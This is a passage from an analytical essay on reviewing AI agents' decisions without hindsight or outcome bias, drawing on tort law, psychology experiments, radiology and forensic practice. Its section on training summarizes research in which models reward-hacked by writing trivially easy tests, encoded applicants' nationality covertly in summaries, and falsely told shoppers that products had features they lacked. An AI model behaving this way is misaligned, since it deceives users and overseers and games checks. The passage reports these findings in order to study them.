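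Real records leave things out, so the harm may keep some value. What matters is the remaining ratio,

P(harm | careless, record) / P(harm | careful, record),

which approaches 1 as the record covers more of the ways in which carelessness leads to harm. If the ratio were still 1.5 after the reviewer had found the skipped check, the harm would raise the chance of carelessness from 69% to 77%. That could matter in a close case, but it is much less than the jump from 20% to 56%.

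A record can omit the result of a check the agent never ran, such as looking up a table's owner. If an investigation after a loss finds an owner's name, the reviewer can still count it against the agent, because the name was already there and the loss only led the reviewer to look. But the reviewer should also find out how many abandoned tables list an owner, since nobody investigates those.

### When the decision maker knew more than the judge

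The experiments on outcome bias were designed to exclude inferring a bad decision from a bad outcome, but Baron and Hershey consider that inference legitimate elsewhere. A judge who knows only that a space shuttle has exploded can reasonably suspect a bad decision.

Hershey and Baron (1992) generalized this in *Judgment by outcomes*, arguing that an outcome is a valid but imperfect sign of a decision's quality whenever the decision maker has, or ought to have, more information than the judge. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that their argument was a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Bad decisions may tend to have bad outcomes, but it doesn't follow that bad outcomes tend to come from bad decisions. In the example above, if only 2% of decisions were careless, harm would raise the chance of carelessness to just 9%. So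 the objection holds against inferring from harm that a decision was *probably* careless, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that harm makes carelessness *more* probable.

Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, applies the point to courts and illustrates it with two urns. One holds 75 red balls and 25 black ones, and the other holds 25 red and 75 black. An experimenter chooses an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball, shows it only to Group 1 and puts it back. Group 2 should think there is a 50% chance that this ball was red. The experimenter then draws a ball from the same urn and shows it to everyone. If this second ball is red, there is a 75% chance that the urn is the mostly red one, so Group 2 should raise its estimate of the chance that Group 1 saw a red ball to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%.

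The public draw is like an accident, and the private draw is like a warning that only the defendant saw. Sanchirico concludes that a court can rationally use the accident to infer what the defendant knew, if the defendant was in a position to know the risk and is now unable or unwilling to reveal it. But if Group 1 showed its ball to Group 2, the second draw would no longer help Group 2 work out what Group 1 had seen. An AI agent's record comes close to this, because a complete log shows whether a warning reached the model, while a human defendant can keep quiet about one. So when the log is complete, the case for judging by outcomes is weaker for AI agents than for most defendants.

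Removing hindsight bias can also make judgments less accurate. Sanchirico points out that if jurors don't make the rational inference from a bad outcome, the bias may push them in the right direction by accident. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, adds that other features of trials favor defendants, so correcting only the errors that hurt defendants could make verdicts less accurate overall. The same could happen if a developer reviews its own model. The developer controls the logs and has an interest in a favorable verdict, and hiding the damage from reviewers would not change either.

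### Res ipsa loquitur

American and English courts have long allowed juries to infer negligence from some accidents. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window and injured a pedestrian. Chief Baron Pollock said that an accident alone can be evidence of negligence, a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). The American Restatement of Torts allows the inference when the event is of a kind that "ordinarily does not occur in the absence of negligence."

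Kaye (1979), in *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that this wording is misleading if taken literally. In the example above, harm follows only 2% of careful decisions, so it ordinarily does not occur without carelessness, yet 16 of the 36 harms followed careful decisions. Some courts seem to ask whether the accident is more likely with negligence than without it, when they should ask whether negligence is more likely than not, given that the accident happened. In the example, harm is five times as common after a careless decision as after a careful one, but it makes carelessness more likely than not only if more than one in six of all decisions are careless.

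The Oregon Supreme Court made this distinction in *Brannon v. Wood*. A patient had a tumor removed from near his spine, and emergency measures to stop internal bleeding left him paralyzed. The court refused to let the jury infer negligence merely because the injury was rare. The plaintiff had to show that when such an injury occurs, negligence is the more likely cause.

Some scholars want to extend the doctrine to AI. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that someone injured by a robot need not point to a faulty line of code, because circumstantial evidence can prove fault. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for harm caused by AI models. Under it, a plaintiff could bring a case to a jury without further evidence of the developer's negligence if the model behaved much like someone committing a crime or an intentional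 wrong, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety.

Ramakrishnan's test depends on what the model did, so a large loss would not be enough by itself. Deleting a table that looked abandoned would probably not qualify. The test is also for the developer's negligence, which is separate from whether the agent's reading was reasonable, because a developer can take every sensible precaution and still release a model that sometimes acts carelessly.

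Kaye mentions another reason to allow the inference, which applies even when the accident is poor evidence of negligence. If airliners often crashed despite reasonable care, a court might still let juries infer negligence from a crash, to encourage airlines to install recording equipment. Reviewers of AI incidents could similarly presume carelessness when a developer has failed to keep a log. The presumption might sometimes be wrong, but it would give developers a reason to keep better records.

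### When an accurate inference has bad effects

In the preliminary draft *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, Pelled asks whether courts should draw this inference even when it is correct. In one example, two drivers are on a road with a 65 mph limit. A speed camera records the first at 66 mph. The second has crashed, and an expert estimates from the wreckage that this car was also going 66 mph. The two methods are equally accurate, but the second driver is still more likely to have been speeding, because speed makes a crash harder to avoid.

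A bad outcome is much stronger evidence of negligence when precautions work well. In another example, the evidence suggests a 90% chance that an oil company took proper care. An explosion has a 0.1% chance with proper care and a 20% chance without it. After an explosion, the chance that the company was negligent rises from 10% to 96%.

Drivers who know that a court will treat a crash as evidence of speeding may slow down more than is worthwhile. In Pelled's model, inferring carelessness from a bad outcome makes excessive caution worse when precautions do little to reduce the risk. When precautions are very effective, the more likely problem is that careless people escape liability because the court can't be sure what they did, and the inference helps to correct this.

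The record of an AI run usually shows whether the agent asked the user, so the reviewer doesn't need to infer it from the harm. Pelled's model is for courts that can't directly observe how much care someone took, so it usually gives no reason to hold harm against an agent that didn't ask, even though asking is a very effective precaution.

### Learning about the risk

A bad outcome can also be evidence about the risk. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck. Each draw is evidence of how many red cards the deck has, unless you already know the number, as you do with an ordinary deck.

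In the test-data example, the agent had evidence of a 2% chance that the developer wanted to keep the table, and asking was worthwhile only above 2.5%. Suppose the 2% came from 50 similar deletions, one of which was a mistake. After the new loss, the record is 2 mistakes in 51 deletions, or 3.9%, so the next agent should ask. If the 2% came from 1,000 deletions with 20 mistakes, the new figure is 21 in 1,001, or 2.1%, and the next agent should still delete without asking. The first agent's decision was reasonable in both cases.

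### What misbehavior reports leave out

People usually file misbehavior reports because something went wrong. Similarly, Baron and Hershey observe that we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policy decisions that turn out well. Suppose that in the example with 1,000 decisions, someone reports each of the 36 harms and nothing else. Careless decisions make up 56% of the reports but only 20% of all decisions. The reports also miss 180 of the 200 careless decisions, because those caused no harm.

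Reports can also hide improvement. If a new model makes half as many careless decisions, its 100 careless ones lead to 10 harms and its 900 careful ones to 18. Reports fall by 22%, from 36 to 28, although careless decisions have fallen by 50%. Reports will also increase if people use the model more or give it riskier work. And few people will report an agent for asking an unnecessary question, so reports are a poor measure of excessive caution.

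Blinding reviewers to the outcomes does not remove this selection bias, because the cases are chosen before the reviewers see them. If reviewers know that every case began with a complaint, they can also guess that most ended badly.

A developer can correct for selection by sampling records regardless of outcome. If reviewers judge 500 randomly chosen decisions and find 100 careless, the estimated rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16.5% to 23.5%. But that sample should include only about 18 harmful cases. The developer can instead review every known harm and a random sample of the other decisions. If reviewers draw 100 of the 964 decisions that ended well, they should find about 19 careless, which implies about 180 among all 964. Adding the 20 careless decisions that led to harm gives the correct total of 200.

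In 2026, Anthropic scanned Claude's transcripts for incidents nobody had reported. Searches like this make the list of known cases more complete, but they find only what they were designed to detect, so they can't replace a random sample.

### Compensating victims and repairing the system

An organization reviewing an agent's work may need to decide who pays for any damage, as well as whether the agent interpreted the request reasonably. The decision about payment has to take the outcome into account, because without a loss there is nothing to compensate.

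Under strict liability, whoever causes certain kinds of harm must pay for it, however careful they were. Peters reports that Korobkin and Ulen, two legal scholars, recommended using strict liability more widely as a response to hindsight bias. The court doesn't have to decide whether the defendant was careful, so hindsight can't distort that decision.

Strict liability need not make an agent too cautious either. In the test-data example, a developer liable for every loss would expect to lose 4 minutes if the agent deleted the table without asking. The developer would still prefer this to spending 5 minutes on a question. Pelled even suggests that strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities serves to reduce excessive precautions.

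Scholars disagree about whether strict liability suits AI. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity has for other people. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability for businesses could hurt the people it is meant to protect, because it would raise the cost of insuring against injury. Reviewers can judge the agent's interpretation of the request without settling these arguments, which are about who should bear the loss.

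Another purpose of a review is to prevent the next incident. Many software companies hold a blameless postmortem after an outage. The participants assume that everyone acted sensibly on what they knew, and they look for weaknesses in the system that allowed a mistake to do the damage it did. The outcome should count here too, because it helps to show how urgently those weaknesses need fixing. If the agent's deletion was reasonable but destroyed the only copy of a table, the company still needs backups, and a larger loss makes the need more urgent.

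A blameless postmortem can't replace a judgment about whether an AI agent's interpretation was reasonable, because it assumes good faith, and the agent's disposition may be what is in doubt. But there is good reason to keep the two separate, since people will probably be less candid about a missing backup if they expect their answers to be used to assign blame. Ramakrishnan similarly warns that the threat of liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

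### Training on judgments made before or after the consequences

Developers also use judgments of an agent's actions to train it. Two papers from January 2025 differ on whether the judge should see an action's consequences before evaluating it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want the judge to give approval before seeing them. They are concerned about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to choose the action that maximizes

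rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward for the current step and γ is a discount on later rewards. An early action can therefore pay off by making a later reward easier to get. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion. The model maximizes only

rₜ + Aₜ,

where Aₜ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

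In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made it easy to write code that passed. The model trained with MONA received less reward but wrote code that did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

In another test, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided each one from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. For example, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English instead of Welsh.

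Another experiment shows why the overseer has to give approval before the outcome is known. Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by the result when a fixed model finished the task, instead of by the overseer's opinion. The hidden hints came back, because a summary could now score well by influencing the later decision.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recommend the opposite. They studied chatbots that advise shoppers. If shoppers rate a chatbot right after talking to it, their ratings depend on how they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. One model trained on such ratings claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. In RLHS, a second model simulates the purchase and its result before the rating is given, so exaggerating no longer improves the chatbot's rating.

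Liang and colleagues tested both approaches with 200 people, who each used one of two chatbots in an imaginary shop. True utility was −1 if the person bought a product without the required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
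| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

MONA removes the incentive to arrange later events so that an action looks good, while RLHS removes the incentive to mislead the rater. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not stop a model from telling people what they want to hear, and may prevent it from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. They still consider judgments made beforehand safer for future models with superhuman abilities, when combined with other methods against flattery.

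RLHS does not show that outcomes are a good test of whether a reading was reasonable. The chatbot could see each product's features and the shopper could not, and Hershey and Baron defended judging by outcomes in that situation. The shopper's discovery that the television lacked 8K resolution exposed a false claim by the chatbot rather than bad luck. In the test-data example, the agent did not know that the developer needed the table, so the loss does not expose a similar fault.

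Approval given before the consequences are known is therefore the better basis for training an agent to interpret requests, since it matches the ex ante standard. The overseer should judge from the record up to the decision point rather than from the agent's own summary, which could mislead the overseer just as the chatbot misled shoppers. Outcomes can then help catch agents that hid something they knew.

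### What outcome-driven verdicts could teach

Suppose a developer trains an agent on verdicts that are simply "unreasonable" whenever harm follows. Each such verdict carries a fixed penalty K, measured in minutes so that it is comparable with the burden of asking, c. The agent will learn to ask when pK is greater than c, but it should ask when pL is greater than c. With c = 5 and K = 300, the agent can make mistakes in both directions:

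| | Table that is easy to rebuild | Table that is very hard to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 2% | 1% |
| Loss (L) | 20 minutes | 30,000 minutes |
| Expected loss (pL) | 0.4 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Expected penalty (pK) | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| What the agent should do | Delete | Ask |
| What the agent learns to do | Ask | Delete |

In the first case, the agent takes 5 minutes of the user's time to avoid an average loss of 24 seconds. In the second, it saves the user 5 minutes but causes an average loss of 5 hours.

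Accurate ex ante verdicts would avoid both mistakes with the same penalty. The agent would receive no penalty for deleting the first table and a 300-minute penalty for deleting the second without asking, whether or not anyone turned out to need either table. The developer could also correct the outcome-driven penalty by setting it equal to the actual loss, because pK would then equal pL.

That correction still requires enough cases for luck to average out. If the second situation came up 50 times in training, there would be a 61% chance that no deletion caused any harm, in which case the agent would learn only that acting without asking saves time. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* similarly argues that judging by results is sometimes the best way to improve performance, but that expected value at the time of the decision is the better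 standard when the judge already knows a lot about the risks or can't rely on repeated trial and error.

These calculations show what an agent would learn if it responded perfectly to its incentives. Whether real training on biased verdicts teaches agents to ask needless questions or to gamble is still conjecture. The evidence from training is limited and comes from different tasks. Liu and colleagues' household agent learned more from judges that had seen the whole run, but it had no user to ask. Nakayashiki's result is closer, since models sometimes abandoned the better tool after reading a lesson based on an unlucky failure. But that lesson was a note in a prompt, and training could have a larger or smaller effect.

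## Remedies tried in courts, medicine and forensic science

If the record is complete, a harmful outcome should have little or no effect on a reviewer's judgment of how the agent interpreted the request. Courts, hospitals and forensic laboratories face the same problem when they review human decisions. Their remedies differ in how much willpower they require from the reviewer, ranging from warnings, which rely on it entirely, to hiding the outcome, which requires none.

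### Warning people about hindsight

In the Duluth flood trial, Kamin and Rachlinski tested repeated warnings against hindsight bias. The judge told one group of mock jurors, before and after the evidence, that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways the events might have gone differently. The city's lawyer also asked them to imagine that no flood had come and that an operator had sat in a booth all winter for nothing. Of the jurors who heard all this, 56% held the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those who did not, and their estimates of the risk were no lower.

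With about 25 students in each group, the warning could have lowered the liability rate by as much as 29 percentage points or raised it by as much as 25. But other studies also suggest that warnings don't help. Peters describes one in which Fischhoff told people that earlier participants had exaggerated how much they would have known, and asked them to do everything they could to avoid this. It made no significant difference. Nor did telling people to work harder, or paying them modest sums for correct estimates. The psychologist Hal Arkes wrote that "motivated subjects will merely perform the suboptimal behavior with more enthusiasm." The usual explanation is that the bias is largely automatic, so people can't correct a distortion they don't notice.

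Professionals also have trouble ignoring an outcome, even when told to. In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020) gave 633 European insolvency specialists a case in which a new chief executive draws up a risky plan to save a failing company. Most of the specialists investigated or decided directors' liability in their work. Half of them read that the company then went bankrupt. The researchers told this half to ignore the bankruptcy and estimate how likely it had been when the executive presented the plan. Their estimates averaged 52.1%, compared with 48.5% among specialists who had read no ending (d = 0.20).

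That gap is small. The instruction may have helped to keep it small, but we can't tell, because nobody estimated the likelihood after reading of the bankruptcy without the instruction. The bankruptcy had a larger effect on how the specialists rated the plan. On an 11-point scale where higher numbers are worse, they gave it 6.2 after the bankruptcy and 4.8 without an ending (d of about 0.66). They also thought the executive more legally responsible after the bankruptcy.

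Strohmaier and colleagues suspect that a wish to blame someone drives part of the bias. Belief in free will tends to go with a readiness to punish, and specialists who held that belief strongly marked the plan down almost twice as much after the bankruptcy as those who held it less strongly. If that explanation is right, an instruction about probability will not correct all of the bias.

In a 1998 experiment by Stallard and Worthington, also described by Peters, a defense lawyer's appeal to mock jurors reduced the effect of knowing the outcome. The lawyer told them that the plaintiff wanted them to be a "Monday-morning quarterback" and ended by asking them not to second-guess the defendants. Knowing the outcome raised findings of negligence from 29% to 57% without the appeal, but only to 37% with it, so the appeal removed 20 of the 28 percentage points. However, a good closing speech could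 also help a careless defendant, so a lower rate of liability is not by itself evidence of better judgment.

Reviewers may also take more care if they have to justify their verdict to someone. Peters cites research by Philip Tetlock in which people thought in more complex ways when they had to explain themselves to an audience whose views they didn't know. When they knew the audience's views, they tended to shift their own toward them. An employee who reviews the company's own model for a manager hoping to see it cleared already knows the audience's view. In the few studies of groups of three to five people, discussion slightly reduced hindsight bias.

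### Making people explain other outcomes

Mental exercises give the reviewer a specific task instead of a general instruction to be fair. In a 1988 study, Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses and told some of them which was correct. They asked part of each group to list one piece of evidence for each diagnosis before estimating how likely each one was. Among those who listed the evidence, knowing the correct diagnosis no longer had a statistically significant effect on the estimates.

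Lowe and Reckers tried something similar with people from an Arizona jury pool, who rated an auditor's work on a company. The average rating was 4.91 among people who weren't told what happened to the company and 2.97 among those told it had gone bankrupt. A third group was also told of the bankruptcy, but considered outcomes in which the company survived, estimated how likely these had been, and added an outcome of their own. Their average was 4.21. The exercise cut the gap by about two-thirds, from 1.94 points to 0.70.

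The judge in the Duluth trial had also asked jurors to think of other outcomes, but nobody checked whether they did. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that participants in the successful studies had to state reasons or list supporting facts, and they suggest a verdict form on which jurors would write out the alternatives. Rachlinski later concluded that such exercises were too intrusive for a courtroom, an objection that does not apply to a developer designing its own review form.

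Explaining too many alternative outcomes can overcorrect hindsight bias. According to Peters, a study by Nario and Branscombe found that explaining one alternative eliminated the bias, while explaining several pushed estimates of the real outcome's likelihood below those of people who had never learned it. Asking for alternatives can also increase the bias if they are hard to find. Strohmaier and colleagues describe research in which people who struggled to imagine a different ending took the difficulty as a sign that the real one had been likely. Asking for one or two concrete alternatives is therefore probably safer than asking for ten. In a study of victim blaming, however, explaining a neutral ending did not reduce the blame.

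### Four remedies compared

Kneer and Skoczeń tested several remedies on the same two stories. One is about Ms. Russel, the farmer who did not install flood protection. In the other, a man named John tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection, and either meets no other cars or injures a driver.

In one version, participants estimated the probability of harm before they learned the ending, and then answered again afterwards. In another, they read two possible endings before learning which had happened. In a third, an expert witness stated the probability, which for the flood was 5%. A separate group judged the lucky and the unlucky person side by side. The table gives the effect of a bad ending on blame and punishment, measured as d:

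| Remedy | Blame, flood | Blame, car | Punishment, flood | Punishment, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| Estimate the probability first | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Read both possible endings | 0.48 | Not significant | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Expert states the probability | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| Judge both people side by side | 0.49 | Below 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

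The participants who read both endings of the flood story had their own comparison group, which received no remedy and showed effects of 0.94 for blame and 1.22 for punishment. Reading both endings of that story therefore roughly halved the effect on blame and cut the effect on punishment by almost two-thirds.

Estimating the probability first was the weakest of the four remedies. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined the results from the two stories, it did not significantly reduce the effect of the ending on judgments of negligence or blame. The other three remedies reduced both effects. The early estimate may have helped little because participants could replace it once they knew what had happened.

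The expert's figure reduced the effect of the ending on how likely people thought the flood had been from d = 0.66 to 0.10. Even so, more than half of the participants gave a probability above the 5% they had just read. Participants also still blamed and punished the unlucky farmer more, as one would expect if outcome bias does not depend only on the estimated risk.

In the experiment, the researchers chose the 5% themselves. In a real case, an expert who knows about the flood may overestimate the risk too and pass the error on to others, who are more likely to accept it from an expert. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts need to choose such experts carefully because their figures have so much influence. For an AI incident, the person who estimates p should not know how the run ended.

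Judging two people side by side is hard to arrange, because a reviewer would have to find or invent a second case that differed only in luck.

### Rules that fix the viewpoint

A court can adopt a legal test that requires a decision to be judged from the viewpoint of the time it was made, instead of relying on each juror or judge to remember the risk of hindsight. The best-known American example is *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 Supreme Court case. Dethorne Graham, who was diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue, hurried out and got back into the car. Officer Connor found this suspicious and stopped them. Other officers handcuffed Graham, who suffered a broken foot and other injuries before Connor learned that nothing had happened in the shop.

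The Court held that judges and juries must assess police force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. They should also allow for the fact that officers often have to decide in seconds. Graham's innocence, which Connor discovered only later, therefore cannot make the force unreasonable. But Graham's behavior at the time can count, as can anything else a reasonable officer would have noticed.

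This rule is close to the ex ante standard for an AI agent's reading of a request, with "a competent, careful agent" in place of "a reasonable officer". People applying the rule know which question to answer, but they still have to answer it while knowing what happened. Some evidence on how well they do this comes from a related area of law, police searches, which are legal or illegal regardless of what they turn up. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a study in which students and adults called for jury service sympathized more with a man suing the police when the search had found nothing than when it had found damning evidence.

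Judges may be better at ignoring outcomes. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Wistrich and others in which judges ignored the result of a search when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for it. Judges also rule on search warrant requests, so they have practice answering this question before anyone knows the result. Few reviewers of AI incidents have had similar practice.

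### *Barnes v. Felix* and the choice of a time span

A rule against hindsight bars reviewers from using what was learned later, but it doesn't set how far back they should look, which was the issue in *Barnes v. Felix*. In 2016, Officer Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes on a highway near Houston because of unpaid tolls on the car. During the stop, Barnes began to drive away. Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car and about two seconds later fired the first of two shots, and Barnes died.

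The lower courts applied a "moment of threat" rule, so they considered only the two seconds in which Felix was clinging to a moving car, and not what led up to them, including his decision to jump onto the car. On that view, he had reason to fear for his life.

In 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this rule. Judges have to consider all the relevant circumstances, with no fixed limit on how far back they look. Earlier events can count for or against an officer, because they can make an ambiguous movement look threatening or harmless. The Court did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger should count against him.

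The moment-of-threat rule avoided hindsight, since Felix could see everything in those two seconds when he fired, but it left out earlier events. An ex ante review of an AI agent can make the same mistake. Suppose an agent nearly fills a disk with needless copies and, fifty commands later, deletes a table because the database is about to crash for lack of space. A reviewer who reads only the last ten commands may think the deletion was a sensible response to an emergency, without seeing that the agent caused it.

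Earlier parts of the record can also count in the agent's favor. For example, the developer may have written that morning that anything untouched for a year could be deleted. The reviewer should therefore read everything up to the decision point. If the agent's needless copying helped create the emergency, the reviewer can judge the copying as a separate decision, based on what the agent could have known when it copied. The deletion may have been reasonable even if the copying was not.

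### Rules that replace the judgment

Other legal rules replace the question of reasonableness with one that hindsight is less likely to distort. Under the business judgment rule, American courts generally do not second-guess decisions by company directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflicting interest. Strohmaier and colleagues quote the courts' explanation that "after the fact litigation is a most imperfect device."

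Under the business judgment rule, courts look at how directors made a decision rather than at the decision itself. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court denied the rule's protection to directors who had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation and without seeing any documents about the deal. The court objected to their lack of preparation, which a judge can assess without deciding whether the price was right.

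A similar rule for AI agents would test whether the agent looked at the relevant files, noticed that the request was unclear and was trying to do what the user wanted. This would be useful for detecting a bad disposition, but it would excuse an agent that checked everything, meant well and still settled on a reading that no competent agent would have acted on. Arkes and the law professor Cindy Schipani considered judging doctors by a good-faith standard like the one for directors but, according to Peters, rejected it and recommended split trials instead.

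Courts can also ask whether the defendant did what others in the same line of work usually do. The custom existed before the accident, so nobody can have invented it in hindsight. Rachlinski therefore wants courts to rely on custom more widely. In most fields, however, following custom is only some evidence of care. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio to pick up the weather forecast, and most tugs then did not carry one. Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. American courts traditionally made an exception for doctors and judged them by medical custom, but Peters thought in 1999 that courts were slowly abandoning it.

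Common practice among AI agents is a weaker guide than common practice among doctors, because a few developers shape it and can change it with the next model. If all the leading agents tend to delete without making a backup, that shows only that they share a fault. A written rule from before the incident is more useful. If a company had told its agents never to delete a table without a backup, a reviewer could check whether the agent complied, regardless of how much data was lost. But such rules cover only the situations someone foresaw, and underspecified requests often fall outside them.

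American law also keeps from jurors some evidence that would encourage hindsight bias. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a defendant's repairs or other safety measures after an accident to prove negligence. The plaintiff may use them for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes this. The traditional reason for the rule is that people would hesitate to make repairs if these counted as an admission of fault. Rachlinski also values the rule as a protection against hindsight bias, since adding a railing after an accident makes the earlier lack of one look careless.

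The same reasoning applies when a developer changes an agent after an incident. If the developer adds a confirmation step before every deletion, a reviewer who reads about it in the documentation could easily assume that the earlier agent should have stopped to ask.

### Hiding the outcome or other information

The remaining remedies work by controlling what the person judging gets to see:

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Main cost |
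|---|---|---|---|
| Split trial | How badly the plaintiff was hurt | The jurors who decide liability | The plaintiff can't tell the whole story at once |
| Blind re-reading | What later tests or scans found | Radiologists re-reading the original scan | Several readers' time, plus other scans to mix in |
| Blinded expert | Which side is paying | The expert witness | An intermediary has to choose and pay the expert |
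| Sequential unmasking | The suspect's sample and other case details, until the first finding is on file | The forensic examiner | Someone else has to filter the file, and the work takes longer |

In a split trial, the jury decides whether the defendant is liable before it hears about the damages. Peters reports two studies in which splitting the trial made a considerable difference to who won. In the real cases that Zeisel and Callahan studied in 1963, defendants won 34% of ordinary trials and 56% of split ones, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. In a simulation by Horowitz and Bordens, plaintiffs won 87.5% of single trials and 62.5% of split ones, but the plaintiffs who won split trials received larger awards.

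These figures show that splitting a trial favors defendants, but not that it makes verdicts more accurate. Even a split trial hides only part of the outcome, because jurors can see that someone is suing and so know that something went wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski think that hiding the accident itself may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but they expect enormous practical difficulties. Plaintiffs' lawyers also have reason to object. In Stetson University's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, a torts teacher describes the 1959 Buffalo River accident on which the Duluth story was based, and shudders at the thought of presenting it to a jury without the drifting ships, the ice or the bridge.

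The legal scholars Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler proposed a different kind of split, in which jurors first decide what the defendant should have done without knowing what the defendant chose. In their example, a food plant must decide whether to add a chemical to its waste. Adding it makes bacterial infections less likely but cancer more likely. Jurors know there is a lawsuit, but they can't tell from that which option the plant chose. As Peters notes, this works only when either choice could have led to the lawsuit. Many underspecified requests meet that condition, because an agent can cause harm either by acting or by waiting for an answer.

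### Reading the scan again without the diagnosis

Radiology provides the clearest measurement of how hiding the outcome can affect judgments, because the original scans remain unchanged. When a patient turns out to have cancer, a lawyer can ask another radiologist whether it was already visible on an earlier scan. Brady (2016) warns in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* that knowing the diagnosis often influences expert witnesses judging whether a reasonable radiologist would have seen the cancer.

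Brady cites a 1993 study by Harvey and colleagues that re-examined the earlier mammograms of women whose breast cancer had shown up on a later one. Radiologists who knew about the later findings saw signs of cancer in 75% of the earlier mammograms, compared with 41% in blind readings.

Some of those 34 may have contained real signs that were easy to find once the reader knew where to look. The original radiologist did not know where to look, so blind reading is the fairer comparison. But the 41% shows that another radiologist could often see the cancer without hindsight, so blinding does not excuse every miss.

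Even a visible sign does not prove that the first radiologist was negligent. Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which held that negligence depends on whether the radiologist used reasonable skill and care. A careful radiologist can follow all the proper procedures and still miss something that an average colleague would have found. A reviewer of an AI agent likewise needs to ask whether a careful agent could have acted on that interpretation of the request, which is a more lenient test than whether most agents would have.

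One blind reader is not enough, because radiologists often disagree. In a 2010 study that Brady describes, three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with colleagues' earlier readings in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. A lawyer who asks only one radiologist for a blind reading could easily have got the opposite answer from another.

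The blind reader should also have everything the original radiologist had. In another of Brady's examples, five radiologists read the same X-rays twice, and their average accuracy rose from 77% to 80% when they received information about the patient. Removing that information along with the diagnosis would make the comparison unfair. Similarly, a reviewer of an AI agent should see the earlier messages and files the agent had, even if some of them hint at how the run might end.

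A blind reading is also much less useful if the reader knows it is for a lawsuit. People sue over scans in which someone missed something, so the reader will search harder than a radiologist doing routine work. Mixing the disputed scan with others, most of them normal, makes the conditions more realistic, but the reader has to review many more scans.

### Hiding who is paying

Blinded experts address a different bias. In an ordinary American trial, each side hires its own expert witness, who knows which answer the client would prefer. To blind the expert, an intermediary chooses someone qualified and sends them the case file without saying which side asked for the opinion.

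Robertson and Yokum tested how jurors respond to blinded experts in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (2012). Mock jurors watched a video of a staged malpractice trial with a medical expert on each side. When one side's expert was blinded, the odds of a verdict for that side roughly doubled. The experiment measured how persuasive blinded experts are, not whether their opinions are more accurate.

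This arrangement doesn't protect against hindsight or outcome bias, because the expert still knows that the patient was harmed. It is useful for AI incidents because an outside expert who doesn't know whether the developer or the user who lost data asked for the opinion can't slant it to please the client. Whoever commissioned the opinion can still withhold an unfavorable one, unless they have promised in advance to publish it.

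### Committing to a finding before seeing the context

Forensic examiners often compare a sample from a crime scene with one from a suspect. If they see the suspect's sample first, they may find matching features in a blurred or mixed crime scene sample that they would not otherwise have noticed. Details about the case can have the same effect.

In a 2006 experiment, Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match years earlier in real casework. They told the experts that these were the prints that had led the FBI to wrongly link an Oregon lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. One expert stood by the match, three now said that the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

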